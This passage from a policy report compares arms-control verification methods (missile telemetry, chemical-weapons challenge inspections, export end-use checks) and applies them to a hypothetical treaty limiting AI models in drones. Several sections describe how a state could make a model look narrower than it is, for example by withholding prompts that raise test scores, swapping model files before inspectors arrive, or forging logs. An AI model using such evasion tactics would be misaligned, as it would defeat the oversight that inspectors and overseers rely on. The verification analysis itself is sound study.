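| Warhead releases | Included | Excluded: the data ended with the command to separate the bus |
| Deadline | 65 days after the flight | 60 days after the yearly decision on numbers |

The right to choose which launches to share was important because a state could encrypt its most sensitive tests and share a routine one. If it might want to share a launch, it had to leave the telemetry unencrypted and announce the radio frequencies beforehand. The recording stopped before the bus released anything, so a rival could no longer use it to count warheads.

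The two sides never came close to exchanging telemetry on five launches a year. Every year from 2012 to 2019, the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed that each side would share telemetry on one launch from the previous year, for a total of eight American and eight Russian flights. After the 2012 decision, The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that sharing a single launch set a bad precedent and made the exchange less useful for transparency. A state can still use one recording to correct a bad estimate of one missile, but it cannot follow a whole missile programme from one flight a year chosen by its rival.

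### The end of the exchange and of the treaty

The commission stopped meeting when the coronavirus pandemic began. It resumed in October 2021, as Bugos reported for the Arms Control Association. In February 2023, Russia told the United States that it was suspending New START. On 1 June, the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that the United States would provide no more telemetry. It explained that the treaty called for an exchange on an agreed number of launches, and that Russia had refused to meet to agree on that number. The United States continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to Inside Defense.

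The United States and Russia exchanged no telemetry in 2024 either, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). In the report, American officials could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. They were highly confident that Russia had not exceeded it on a large scale but thought that it might have done so by a small number for part of the year. They attributed their uncertainty to the loss of inspections, data declarations and notifications, and did not mention telemetry. This is consistent with what American officials had said in 2010, that the exchange was useful but the treaty's limits did not depend on it.

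The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing its limits if the United States did the same. President Trump turned the offer down and, on the day the treaty expired, called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". No agreement now obliges either country to leave its telemetry unencrypted or to share it.

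On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December, the United States was not negotiating limits with Russia or China, Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

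### "Tested in an ABM mode"

SALT II, START and New START dealt with missiles that had only one serious military use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 posed a harder problem because it restricted defences against long-range missiles but allowed defences against aircraft. Both kinds of defence use radars and interceptor missiles, and a good enough air-defence system might also stop some missile warheads.

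The ABM Treaty forbade the two states to give air-defence equipment the ability to counter long-range missiles, or to test it "in an ABM mode". The ban on testing was easier to monitor than the ban on the ability itself, but the treaty did not define "in an ABM mode". In April 1972 the United States published its own examples, which included flying an interceptor against a target that moved like a long-range missile and using a radar to track such a target during reentry. The United States exempted radars used at test ranges for safety or measurement.

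That exemption soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed the radar of a Soviet SA-5 air-defence system operating while ballistic missiles flew over a test range. The Soviet Union might have been teaching an air-defence radar to track warheads or using a convenient radar to monitor its own tests, and the signals looked much the same from a distance. The United States raised the matter in 1975. Soviet officials replied that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or measurement, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The two governments agreed on a more detailed definition in 1978 and added rules in 1985 on running both kinds of system at the same time. The Reagan administration still concluded in 1985 that the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the ban.

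In 1997, American and Russian negotiators agreed on numerical limits for defences against shorter-range missiles. A state could deploy these defences if the interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and the state never tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. A rival could check these figures with radar without having to decide what the test was for. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

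Even a precise limit on tests does not rule out capability beyond that limit. An interceptor that hits a target at 5 kilometres per second might well hit a faster one. The negotiators relied on military caution, because a government is unlikely to depend on a defence to protect its cities if it has never tried that defence against the real threat.

### Would tests reveal as much about an AI model?

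Judging missiles by their tests depended on four assumptions: that armed forces had to test their missiles, that rivals could observe the tests, that the measurements were enough to set bounds on a missile's capabilities, and that the missiles in service matched the type tested. Each assumption is weaker for the two states that have promised to put only narrow models in their drones.

A developer can hardly avoid testing a drone's target recogniser on its declared task, because an army wants to know how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank. But a general model also learns undeclared skills from its broad training data, and it has them whether or not anyone tests them. The two states could copy the ABM Treaty and ban tests on undeclared tasks, which might make a careful commander reluctant to rely on untested abilities. However, software is easy to test in secret, and a state would need only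 an afternoon and an office computer to find out whether its model could also choose targets.

A rival would also not see the test, because it runs on an office computer and the AI model writes its results to a file in the same room, whereas a missile rises above the horizon and has to send its data home by radio. Drone trials are a partial exception, since drones fly outdoors and many transmit video. A rival might see a drone lose its radio link, change course and pick out a new kind of target. That would be suspicious, but ordinary navigation software could account for the change of course.

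The two states could agree to hand over records of AI tests, as START's parties handed over telemetry tapes, but the records would be harder to check. A state that received a tape could compare it with its own recording of the missile's broadcast. It would have no recording of its own to compare with an AI test log, so the owner could run the test 50 times and submit the least alarming result. Letting the rival bring its own images and watch the test would solve that problem, but it would also show the rival which images fool the recogniser. Throw-weight is safer to reveal, because knowing how much a missile carries does little to help anyone shoot it down.

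The premise about measurements holds up worst. Suppose the owner of the missile in the worked example tries to hide its strength by flying it with 7 tonnes of payload instead of 17. The lighter missile's acceleration rises from 25 to 100 m/s², and the formula gives a remaining mass of 30 ÷ (100/25 − 1) = 10 tonnes. A rival can multiply 10 tonnes by 100 m/s² to recover the same thrust as before, and then calculate how much more the missile could have lifted. The attempt to look weak fails because the laws of physics let the rival use one test to work out how the missile would perform in others.

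Nobody has such an equation for AI models. A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, which may be less than the most it can do, and small changes in those conditions can greatly change the result. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reports that Google's PaLM model solved about 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when its prompt contained sample questions with bare answers, and about 57 per cent, with the same weights, when the samples also showed the working. An owner who wanted the model to look narrow could leave out the better prompt, and an inspector could not detect the omission from the lower score.

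The premise that the tested item matches the deployed ones is in one way stronger for software. Copies of a file are identical, whereas missiles from the same factory differ slightly, so a test of one copy holds for all of them. But a technician can replace a drone's model in minutes, while giving a missile a new payload takes a lot of work and usually more test flights. The drone's owner would therefore also have to show that the tested file is still the one on board.

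The type rule would be the easiest part of this record to adapt. The two states could agree that if any copy of a model version ever performs a second kind of task well, every drone with that version counts as carrying a general model. Inspectors would not have to test each drone or establish what the owner meant to do with the extra ability. The rule would err on the side of caution, as SALT II did at Derazhnya.

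The two states would then need to agree on what counts as a new version of a model. SALT II defined a new missile type by differences of more than 5 per cent in features such as length and throw-weight. A similar threshold for changes to a model's numbers would be unreliable, because retraining can change nearly all of them without noticeably affecting what the model does, while brief further training on a new task may change them very little and still add an ability. Counting every retrained file as a new version would let the owner escape a bad test result by retraining the model slightly, but letting retrained files keep the old version's status would allow a model that had passed as narrow to gain new abilities without another test.

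## Inspection on demand: challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike a missile test, which is visible from abroad, nerve agent production can be hidden inside an ordinary-looking building. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore gives every member the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory. By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had used this right, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

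### Routine inspections, challenges and investigations of alleged use

Most OPCW inspections are routine. Inspectors visit sites that a state has declared, such as weapons stores, destruction plants and factories that handle listed chemicals, and compare what they find with the declaration. The OPCW planned 200 such inspections in the chemical industry for 2025. Routine inspections can take place without any suspicion of a violation, but they do not cover sites that the state has left undeclared.

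A challenge inspection begins with one member's suspicion of another and can take inspectors to an undeclared site. *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*, an American regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, describes the possible targets as "any facility or location" in a member's territory or any other place under its jurisdiction or control. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* counts a state's military bases abroad and territory it occupies among the places under its control.

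An investigation of alleged use begins with a reported attack. Inspectors collect samples and munition fragments and interview victims and witnesses to find out whether someone used a chemical as a weapon. They can confirm an attack without learning where the attacker keeps any remaining stock of the chemical.

### From the request to the report

*Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the relevant annex, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the timetable of a challenge. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. It must name the suspected state, the point of entry the inspectors should use, the provisions it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location at first, but the director-general must give it to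 the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due. The director-general also picks the team, which may not include nationals of either state.

The suspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Only the Executive Council can stop it, and that takes a three-quarters majority (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), or 31 of the council's 41 members. Under Article IX of the convention, they have 12 hours to vote and must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it.

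For an undeclared site, these are the latest times the annex allows, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

| Hours | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The suspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 | The suspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
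| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts watching the exits |
| 108 | The team gets access inside the perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the suspected state agrees to extend it |

The accusing state draws the perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The suspected state can propose a different perimeter if it encloses the whole of the original area. The suspected state and the inspectors can negotiate for up to 24 hours at the point of entry and another 72 hours at the site. If they still disagree, the suspected state's perimeter is used. The suspected state must still give access within the original perimeter, so objecting can delay the inspection but not reduce the area it covers. The 108-hour limit for granting access is the sum of the 36 hours allowed for reaching the site and the 72 hours of negotiation there.

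Inspectors get into declared sites much faster than undeclared ones. They must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most types of declared site they enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

Exit monitoring is meant to prevent evidence from being removed during these delays. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they log and film the traffic and can inspect vehicles that leave. They may not inspect people who leave, or their private cars. They can also take wipe, air, soil and waste water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. If the suspected state gets the minimum notice, vehicles can leave unrecorded for 24 hours, 12 before the team lands and 12 after. The inspectors might not reach the perimeter until 48 hours after the notice.

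A state that used every permitted delay could keep inspectors out for five days after the notice. Once inside, they have 84 hours (three and a half days). The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The final report also assesses how well the state cooperated, so obstruction goes on the record. An observer from the accusing state can accompany and advise the team, but sees only what the inspected state allows.

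The Executive Council then considers whether the state has broken the convention. Such a decision takes two-thirds of its members, or 28 votes. According to Trapp, some negotiators expected the council to judge compliance while others insisted that each government should judge for itself, and the convention's text does not clearly settle the matter.

### Managed access

The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under this compromise, called managed access, the state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site.

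Suppose inspectors want to enter a hangar where the air force is building a secret aircraft. The state could cover the aircraft and let the inspectors look in from the doorway. If they suspected that a bulge under the cover was a tank of nerve agent, the state could lift one corner. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, and if it refuses full access, it must offer another way to settle the question.

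The state may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If two of 20 identical bunkers contain shells and the inspectors choose five, they have a 45 per cent chance of opening at least one that does. If they choose ten, the chance is 76 per cent.

A full chemical analysis of samples from a pesticide factory could reveal a trade secret. The annex therefore lets the inspected state restrict the analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's three schedules and their breakdown products. Inspectors commonly use a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its compounds, breaks each compound into fragments and measures their masses. Each compound produces a characteristic pattern, which software looks up in a library. Inspectors can restrict the analysis by loading only the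 scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products into the library and setting the software to report only matches.

An analyser restricted in this way will miss weapons that are not on the schedules, although the convention's purpose-based definition bans them too. In February 2026, five European governments announced they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a frog. The director-general replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). But epibatidine is not on the schedules, so the restricted analyser would not report it.

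### Why no state has demanded one

The 2025 update found that no member had requested an investigation of alleged use either. In March 2026 the OPCW was still handling its most serious cases in other ways, with special missions in Syria, technical help for Ukraine, and discussions among members about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

One possible explanation is that accusing another state is politically risky. The accuser has to identify itself, and if the Executive Council finds that it abused the right, the council has to consider making it pay for the inspection. Even after a damning report, the council needs 28 votes to act, and Trapp describes the OPCW's governing bodies as polarised since the chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England.

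But the United States has openly accused Iran. In November 2018 the American ambassador, Kenneth Ward, told a meeting of OPCW members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and had a programme to obtain banned toxic munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). American officials had made similar charges since the convention's first years, and Iran had denied them. The United States, Israel and several allies still assess that Iran has an illicit programme, according to Stricker (2026), *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memo for a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. The United States has therefore accepted the consequences of accusing Iran for more than two decades without demanding the inspection that might have proved it right.

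Weak evidence is a better explanation. A government may have good reason to believe a weapons programme exists but not know which building to name. Its best evidence may also come from an informer it does not want to expose. In the Sudanese case, the director-general told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the OPCW had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action. OPCW staff have no authority to act on their own initiative in such a case, so nothing happens until a government makes a formal request.

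An accuser may also fear a clean result. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site contains weapons, but inspectors would find them only half the time because the owner has days to move them. Out of 100 such sites, 80 contain weapons. Inspectors find weapons at 40 sites and nothing at the other 60, of which 40 had weapons and 20 did not. After a clean report, the probability that the site contained weapons is therefore 40 ÷ 60, or 67 per cent. The accuser should still think the other state is probably guilty, but it will struggle to persuade anyone else. This would account for American behaviour towards Iran, but the evidence is circumstantial because governments seldom explain why they did not act.

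Finally, members have easier options than a challenge inspection. Trapp credits informal clarification, technical help and deadlines with resolving various cases of states falling short of their obligations. When someone has used a chemical weapon, the victim's government can invite OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory without formally accusing anyone. After each of three such visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

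These routes largely explain why no state has asked for an investigation of alleged use. They do not explain the Iranian case, because the United States cannot invite inspectors into Iran. Weak evidence and the fear that inspectors would find no violation are more likely reasons there.

### What Syria left out of its declaration

Syria offers an unusual check on how well inspections work, because its government hid weapons from the OPCW and later fell, and the new government let inspectors look for them. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*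 (2026).

Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. They have raised 26 issues with it since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had. Syria missed the deadline, and in 2021 the members suspended some of its rights.

Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection during those years. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) considered this option after the 2018 attack on Douma, in which a gas-cylinder bomb killed about 43 people. One reason not to request a challenge inspection was that the 2013 decision on Syria's weapons already let the OPCW inspect other sites that a member identified as part of the programme. A challenge would have added a strict timetable, but someone would still have had to know where to look.

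President Assad's government in Syria, which fell in December 2024, had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. By May 2026, with help from the new government and experts from the old weapons programme, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four, roughly one in five, might have to be declared. A foreign government choosing a site from the same list without that help would probably have found nothing.

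In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons at several sites in northern and central Syria. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) reports that they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and a stabiliser, hexamine, that investigators had already linked to the Ghouta attack. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used in that attack. The new government declared 42 of the bombs, and inspectors verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency, says that inspectors found more suspicious equipment in early November.

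These discoveries depended little on surprise. The new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). AP reported that the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, still doubts that his country will ever be able to make a completely accurate declaration.

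Inspectors can lose evidence even when the government is helping them. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the government to leave the cylinders in place, and both sides postponed the visit because the area was not safe. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly ended up as scrap. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. A challenge inspection would have brought inspectors to the base much sooner, but a few lorries could probably have removed the cylinders in the 24 hours before anyone had to record the traffic.

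Chemical residues are harder to remove. In August 2025, inspectors took samples from decaying barrels that had been buried. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples taken the following January contained a second agent. Samples taken at another site in November 2025, almost a year after Assad's fall, contained signs of nerve agent.

### Can an unused right deter?

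The right to request a challenge inspection may deter cheating even while it goes unused, because a cheater cannot be sure it will stay unused. A state that takes this risk seriously has to keep its weapons programme small and movable, or disguise it as a legitimate factory. These precautions cost money and limit how much it can produce, which matters under Nitze's standard because a small arsenal is less likely to be militarily significant. The threat of a challenge may also persuade a suspected state to answer questions in private. If few states are cheating, few challenges are needed, so the lack of requests might be a sign of success.

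The threat of a challenge inspection deters a cheater only if the cheater believes it. In the worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring needed at least a 22 per cent chance of exposing a secret effort in each period. If a challenge inspection finds hidden weapons half the time, and nothing else would expose them, other states would have to challenge the cheater in at least 44 per cent of periods. After 28 years without a request, a cheater could reasonably expect challenges to be much rarer. Satellites and defectors also expose cheating, so deterrence does not depend on challenge inspections alone, but this makes it hard to say how much the inspections contribute.

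Syria kept chemical weapons even though any other member of the convention could have requested a challenge inspection. Syria is only one case, and an unusual one, because it joined during a civil war and under threat of American air strikes.

Many governments have also failed to prepare for a challenge inspection. A request has to name a point of entry, but in May 2025, 51 members had not designated any. That month, 107 members had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors could use, and 49 either gave inspectors visas for a year or less or had not supplied proper visa information. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay a mission. It keeps its own staff in practice, and in May 2025 it trained 13 inspectors with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

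### A challenge at a drone base

Suppose the two states in the running case copy the convention's rules. One of them hears from a defector that the drones at one base carry a general model, and demands an inspection. The base gets 12 hours' notice. If loading the permitted target recogniser onto a drone takes five minutes, one technician can reload 144 drones before the inspectors land. If the owner uses every permitted delay, technicians working in shifts, one at a time, can reload 1,440 before the inspectors get inside.

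Exit monitoring would not help much. Someone could send a 500 GB model out of the base over a one-gigabit-per-second cable in a little over an hour. An employee could also carry it out on a drive in a pocket, and the convention's rules do not allow inspectors to search employees.

The two states would also have to rewrite the rules of managed access. According to the FAS copy of the annex, an inspected state may cover its computers and log them off, among other measures. Inspectors can usually do without the computers at a chemical plant, but at the drone base they would be there to examine them.

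The restricted chemical analyser is a more useful precedent. If the two states had approved particular models in advance, inspectors could connect a device that reports only whether the hash of the file in a drone is on the approved list. This check would be stricter than the chemical one, because the analyser detects only the forbidden substances in its library and misses new ones, while the device would flag any file not on the approved list. But the check would show only what was on the drone after the technicians had finished.

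The inspectors would need other traces to find out what software had been there before. Hardware is probably the hardest to alter in five days. A drone built to run a large general model still has a powerful processor and a lot of memory after a technician loads a small recogniser in its place. The owner could say the extra capacity was for future upgrades, so the hardware would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of a violation, unless the agreement itself capped the memory.

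Deleted files sometimes remain on a storage chip until new data overwrites them. The owner can overwrite them deliberately or, if the storage is encrypted, destroy the key and make everything unreadable at once. Maintenance and update logs might show that technicians reloaded 144 drones the night before the inspection, which would be damaging in itself. To hide the reload, the owner would have to forge matching records on the drones, the update server and in the maintenance files.

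Electricity records are less useful. They could show that a data centre had run heavy workloads for several weeks, but not which model it was training. A larger model drains a drone's battery faster, but wind, cold and a heavier payload do too, so battery drain alone would not reliably indicate the model's size.

People may be the best source of information. Former insiders led the OPCW to the Aleppo base, but they spoke only after their government had fallen. Technicians interviewed in front of their commanding officer would probably say much less.

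Nerve agent breaks down into recognisable products on its own, but software keeps a log only if someone designed it to. The two states would therefore have to agree in advance which records each drone must keep and how to stop the owner from altering them.

The accuser would also have more reason to fear a clean result than with chemical weapons. Suppose it is again 80 per cent sure of a violation, but inspectors would find the forbidden model only one time in ten. After a clean report, the probability of a violation is still 72 ÷ 92, or 78 per cent. The accuser has learned almost nothing, and its rival can show the report to the world. The rival can also demand an inspection in return, and because the agreement has only two parties, no third state can make the accusation instead.

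New START's yearly quota of inspections let a state choose a base to inspect without accusing anyone. The drone agreement could also use a quota, or it could require an inspection automatically when an agreed warning sign appeared. Either would make inspections more likely, but the technicians could still reload the drones during the notice period.

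## Checking exported goods at their destination: end-use checks

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm who has an exported item and how they are using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, completed 1,840 of these checks in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The checks took place in 73 countries, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS can order a check without accusing anyone, and a buyer who wants more American goods has a reason to cooperate.

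### From a shipping record to a rating

BIS carries out pre-license checks before goods leave, to establish that the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications after they arrive, to confirm that the buyer has them and is using them as the licence allows. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited the buyer beforehand in fewer than one case in 500.

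The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, sets out the process:

1. An analyst searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments and proposes which ones to check.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and American officials arrange a date.
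3. An official visits the buyer and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. The analyst takes whatever follow-up action the rating requires.

During the visit, the official tries to establish whether the company is what it claims to be, whether it received the item, and whether it has since used it up or sent it abroad. The possible ratings are:

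| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item as the licence and export rules allow | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as the item going to someone else | BIS adds the buyer to an internal watch list and opens a preliminary investigation |
| Unverified | The official could not complete the check | BIS adds the buyer to the watch list and may put it on the public Unverified List |

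BIS looks more closely at licence applications that involve anyone on the watch list. A harsher sanction is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for American goods they could otherwise buy freely. After an unfavorable check, agents may visit the American exporter to find out what it knew about the buyer.

Few people carry out end-use checks. In *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted 11 export control officers in nine countries, plus an analyst in Canada. Pairs of agents travel from the United States to places that no officer covers, and usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week. They visit a given country only once every two or three years.

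### Visits that need the host government's consent

American officials have no authority to enter a warehouse in China, so BIS needs the host government's consent to check goods there. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists a government's failure to schedule a visit among the reasons BIS cannot complete some checks. A government can also limit the checks it allows. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, recalled that China's commerce ministry sometimes gave BIS only half a day for a check, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

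In October 2022, BIS announced that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation with end-use checks could now put a company on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). According to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, BIS begins moving a company to the Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days, and begins moving it to the Entity List after 60 more days. On the day of the announcement, BIS also added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine whose legitimacy it had confirmed.

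Two months later Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, reported a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy. The threat probably helped, but China lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway.

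The same threat did not work on Russia. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List because their government had prevented timely checks, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). BIS was already refusing licences for sensitive goods bound for Russia, so Russian companies had much less trade left to lose. The policy also penalises companies, some of which may be honest, for their government's decisions.

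### The odds of catching a diverted shipment

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, American companies sent about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of them for post-shipment verification, or about one in 14,600. To see what that rate could achieve without any targeting, suppose that buyers diverted 1,000 exports each year, that BIS chose shipments at random, and that its officers recognised every diversion they met. In 2024 the share of diverted exports would have been 1,000 ÷ 1,786,369, or about 0.056 per cent, and 174 checks would have had a

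1 − (1 − 0.00056)^174 ≈ 9 per cent

chance of catching at least one. The table gives the same calculation for each year.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 5% |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 4% |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 3% |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 12% |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 9% |

A 90 per cent chance in 2024 would have required about 4,100 random checks, more than twice as many as BIS completed worldwide in fiscal 2025.

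But BIS does not choose at random. In its reply to the Russia audit, it objected to comparing its checks with all American exports, because most exports fall outside its authority and many, such as farm produce, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, and good targeting greatly improves the odds. If analysts could narrow the 2024 exports to a list of 20,000 that contained half of the diverted shipments, 174 random checks from that list would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one.

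They would still catch only about four of the 1,000. The chance of finding at least one violation is a sensible measure for a treaty between two states, because one clear violation can be enough to show that the other side is cheating. BIS deals with thousands of separate buyers, so it learns little about the others when it catches one smuggler, and the roughly 996 shipments it misses stay where the smugglers sent them.

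BIS also lost track of some of the checks it had chosen to make. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in its case system during the audit. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. It had carried out most of the other 76, but analysts had not sent the results to a supervisor within the required five or ten days. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, but nobody had put the Chinese party on the watch list. The case system does not send reminders, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations for closer supervision.

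### What the Russia-related checks found

The earlier of the two audits, published in May 2026, covers 676 checks that BIS recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Many took place in other countries, because the main worry was that middlemen would buy American goods there and send them on to Russia.

Almost 20 per cent of these checks had a result other than favorable, which BIS cited as evidence that the checks worked, but most of these were visits that officials could not complete. Officials found signs of a violation in 38 of the 582 completed checks, or 6.5 per cent. Random checks of all exports would probably produce a much lower rate, so the targeting has some value. But the rate does not measure how many diversions the analysts missed, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General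 found that BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improved compliance.

Targeting varied by analyst. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. Most did not mention using the official targeting guidelines, and one did not know them. They worked through millions of shipping records by hand, with spreadsheets. In 111 of the 157 cases that the auditors examined closely, the case system lacked supporting records such as invoices and photographs. For seven of these, analysts could not find any documents, not even the report of the visit, so nobody could check the rating later.

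BIS also made few or no checks in some countries where exports were rising quickly. Exports from four large American chip makers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. Public reports have identified both as countries where companies help Russia get American chips despite the controls. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia over fiscal 2022 and 2023. The subcommittee counted 1,304 Russia-related checks in total for those years, almost double the auditors' figure, apparently because it used a broader definition.

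An unsatisfactory rating did not always have consequences either. BIS had not opened an investigation into seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. In 15 of the 94 unverified cases, it had not put the buyer on the watch list, and in 19 more it did so only after the auditors asked. BIS added one buyer to the list 706 days after closing the check. In the meantime, the buyer's licence applications would not have triggered the extra screening that the failed check was supposed to prompt.

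### Replica servers in a warehouse

Even a well-chosen visit can fail if the official cannot tell the real item from an imitation. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. The servers, which are data-centre computers, contained Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. Super Micro Computer, an American company, made them, and the defendants were one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It allegedly claimed to be the final user but had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China.

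Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which stood in a warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. They then allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera filmed the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and putting them on the replicas and their boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the inspection to December 2025 and reports the charge that Sun lied to the inspecting official.

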